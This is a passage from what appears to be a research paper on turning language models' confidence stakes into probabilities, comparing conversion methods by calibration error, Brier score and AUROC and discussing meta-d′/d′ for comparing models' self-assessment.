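The inverse Kelly formula does worst because this model stakes too much, and the formula turns every stake fraction below 1 into a higher probability. It would do much better for a model that staked 40 when it was 70% sure. The fitted curve's error of 0.045 is about as low as this test can measure. With so few answers at each stake, even a perfectly calibrated curve would have an average error of about 0.05 by chance.

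The last row assigns every answer the same probability, 63%, which is the accuracy on the fitting set. It has the lowest calibration error even though its AUROC is 0.50. *CALIBER* (2026) points out this weakness of calibration error. The Brier score correctly ranks the fitted curve above the constant 63%.

The three conversions have the same AUROC because each gives a higher number to a larger stake. A logistic curve always does this if its slope is positive, as it was for all 22 combinations of model and task in *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026). Isotonic regression can change the AUROC by creating ties. If 18 of the 30 answers with a stake of 40 in the fitting set had been right, that group would have been more accurate than the answers with a stake of 60. Isotonic regression would then have given both groups a probability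 of 38/70, or 0.54, and the AUROC on the test set would have fallen from 0.650 to 0.645.

Comparing the AUROC of two models requires more care because, as Servajean and Servajean point out, a model that is better at a task also has more information for judging its own answers. Its AUROC can therefore be higher even if it uses that information no better. For questions with two options, they recommend the ratio meta-d′/d′, which measures how much of the available information the model uses in its confidence ratings. When the task was to detect whether the word "the" had been deleted from a sentence, GPT-5's d′, which measures skill at the task, was more than twice that of the other two models. The differences in the ratio were too small to establish that GPT-5 was meaningfully better at judging its own answers.
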